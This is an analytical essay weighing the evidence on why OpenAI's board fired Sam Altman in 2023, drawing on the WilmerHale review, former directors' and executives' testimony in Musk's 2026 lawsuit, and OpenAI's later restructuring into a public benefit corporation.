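OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024. The summary was only a few paragraphs long, although the lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

The lawyers found that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company told investors and customers. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODAloop (2024), a technology news site.

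OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review contradicts the safety explanation almost point by point, but it supports the honesty explanation only in part. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons, so the lawyers accepted that the directors believed their charge about Altman's candour. The summary does not include a finding on whether the charge was true.

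WilmerHale also criticised the directors for firing Altman quickly, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding does little to clear him, because hardly anything obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, and normally a board only has to decide whether it has good enough reason. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) went further than the article's first sentence, where he was cleared only of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

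Altman regained his board seat on the day of the summary, and three new directors joined with him. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but it did not say which past problems, if any, had prompted these changes.

Outsiders could not check the summary against the lawyers' own words. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no written report had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the directors who joined after the review were briefed orally on the details, but a person involved disputed this. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in telling customers that its products' safety had played no part in the firing. The finding on motive would be weak evidence on its own, but two of the directors who fired Altman have since given much the same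 reason.

### Toner's account of May 2024

Helen Toner set out the old board's complaints in detail on The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the directors in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they learned of it on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in 2026 and added that it had not surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026, in The Verge).

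Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers had already answered this complaint in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that its underlying model had been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the release was reckless. It may also excuse Altman's silence about ChatGPT, which on its own is weak evidence of dishonesty, since a chief executive who expected a minor product might honestly have seen no need to mention it.

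Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund is stronger. The fund invests in young AI companies and carries OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said he had not told the board this, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. Altman gave up control in the spring of 2024, and OpenAI reported the change in a filing with the US securities regulator. The filing confirms who had controlled the fund, but it doesn't show what the directors knew. This example is also the hardest to fit into the safety explanation, because even a director with no worries about AI would want to know who owned the company's investment fund.

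She also accused Altman of giving the board, on several occasions, "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. The directors could not tell how well those processes were working or what needed to change. She gave no specific examples in the interview.

Toner said that two executives had complained to the board about Altman in October 2023. They described "psychological abuse" and brought screenshots and other documents as evidence that he lied and manipulated people. She did not name them. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati are the two executives whose complaints have since become public.

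The same month, Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that their experience at OpenAI showed that an AI company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments must therefore regulate AI companies. In their reply, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events and cited the WilmerHale review. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

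Taylor and Summers were describing Altman's behaviour in 2024, just after he had briefly lost his job over a lack of candour, and this tells us little about how he treated the previous board. But Toner and McCauley's conclusion is also rather broad for a single case. The directors refused to explain their decision to the staff, and they might have kept more support if they had explained it, whatever the investors wanted.

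### One event, two complaints: the GPT-4 approvals

*The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, described the particular case that Toner had left out. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models and features before release. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that this safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

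Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the committee approved it. Altman did not mention the test during a long board meeting, and a director heard about it afterwards from an employee in the hallway. Hagey interviewed dozens of people but did not attribute each scene to a source, so readers in 2025 had to take both stories largely on trust.

If Hagey is right about the three enhancements, the directors had two complaints about Altman, one about safety and one about honesty. If he had told them truthfully that the committee had approved only one enhancement and that he wanted to release the other two anyway, they would have disagreed with him about safety but had no reason to doubt his word, and they could have told him to wait. Even if all three enhancements had been harmless to users, his saying that the committee had approved them all when it had approved one would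 have shown the directors that they could not rely on what he told them about a safety check.

The second problem, unlike the first, casts doubt on other statements. Outside directors meet a few times a year and cannot ask for the paperwork behind every statement, so once they catch one false assurance, they have to wonder about earlier ones they did not check. A director who cares a great deal about safety can therefore decide to dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty without believing that any product on sale is dangerous, and could truthfully tell WilmerHale that product safety was not the reason.

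The example does not prove that Altman lied, because he may have misunderstood the committee's decision or been misinformed about it. It is hard to tell a lie from a mistake when there is only one false statement, so the directors' case depends on there having been many.

### Sutskever's memos

The fullest list of such statements came from Sutskever, who testified about it on 1 October 2025 in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* described this as the first time he had spoken publicly about the events. He confirmed that in the autumn of 2023, at the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to them in a self-deleting email. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote a separate memo about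 Greg Brockman.

The deposition also showed that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and that Sutskever had relied on her account of several incidents without checking with the other people involved. The memo is good evidence of what the directors had read before they voted, but this sourcing makes it weaker evidence that each incident happened as he described it. Sutskever also thought the board had rushed the firing because its members were inexperienced.

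Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. The three departures in 2023 gave him that opportunity. Bloomberg's November 2023 feature traced his part in the firing to quarrels that autumn, but he had evidently made up his mind about Altman well before then.

One episode in the deposition does fit the safety explanation. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew's report for The Information, says that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. Directors who were indifferent to safety would have been less likely to turn to Anthropic. But the directors were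 also looking for someone to run a company whose staff were in revolt, and the talks began only after they had fired Altman, so the talks are poor evidence of why they fired him.

Farrow and Marantz obtained the memos for their New Yorker article, which they discussed with Kate Klonick of Lawfare in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). They described about 70 pages of internal messages, personnel documents and photographs with Sutskever's comments. The memo about Brockman may account for the difference from the 52 pages in the deposition. The first item listed under Altman's "consistent pattern" was "Lying". Sutskever alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, including facts about safety procedures. As with the GPT-4 approvals, the alleged dishonesty was often about safety.

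### The witnesses in Oakland

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves, and his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The lawyers had every reason to pick out the most damaging testimony. However, testimony that the board had fired Altman over reckless products would have helped Musk's case at least as much, and the former directors did not give that as their reason.

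Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing. She described a pattern of behaviour that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. In a video deposition, McCauley made much the same complaints and said senior leaders had also brought concerns to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had heard that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty. McCauley came closest to the safety explanation when she said the board doubted its hold over the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher", though her complaint was still that the directors could not see what was going on.

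The most specific sworn evidence came from Murati. As Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026), for The Verge, she testified that Altman, citing OpenAI's legal department, had falsely told her that a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. Hagey had reported the same incident a year earlier and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. In Hagey's account, Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. This incident is separate from the one involving the three GPT-4 enhancements, for which Hagey's account is still the only public one.

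David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave his opinion on the GPT-4 Turbo incident as an expert for Musk, at $1,500 an hour. He had to assume the facts were as Musk's lawyer stated them, and on that basis he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman but did not support firing him. She said that he was "creating chaos" and would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). (Bloomberg's own report of the trial has her saying this of Musk, apparently in error.) Yet she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

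Sutskever took the stand on 11 May. RTÉ reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Bloomberg's wording is closer to his deposition and makes his actions sound much less like a campaign. He said he later signed the staff letter to save the company from destruction. He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he had a good deal to lose by damaging its chief executive. But he and Murati now each run an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

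Altman testified the next day. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, and spoke of "misunderstandings" with the old board, ABC7 News reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said.

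He had told Bloomberg much the same in January 2025, when he attributed the board's ignorance to how fast he was working. Haste is a plausible excuse for not mentioning ChatGPT, but a weaker one for the GPT-4 Turbo exchange, in which, if Murati is right, he made a definite claim to her about a legal opinion that the lawyers had not given. He may have been misunderstood there too, but several people would have had to misunderstand him in the same way.

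The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims concerned OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

OpenAI no longer has the structure those directors used. In October 2025 it replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares with uncapped returns. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 per cent. At the trial OpenAI's lawyer put the Foundation's stake at $200 billion, a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion valuation.

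Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the reorganisation without properly assessing what it received in return. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford to pursue, Schizer replied that it could have had more money.

The Foundation has a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. Those directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so Altman can lose his job if they dismiss him or if the Foundation replaces them with people who will.

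This formally gives the nonprofit as much power over him as it had in 2023, but the second route adds little in practice because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. Altman was on both, and Taylor chairs both. The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop a model's release. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, had a seat on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Under OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

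Like their predecessors, the directors will depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the directors who joined the board after the firing lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. Of the four who voted to remove Altman, only Adam D'Angelo was still a director when OpenAI reorganised.
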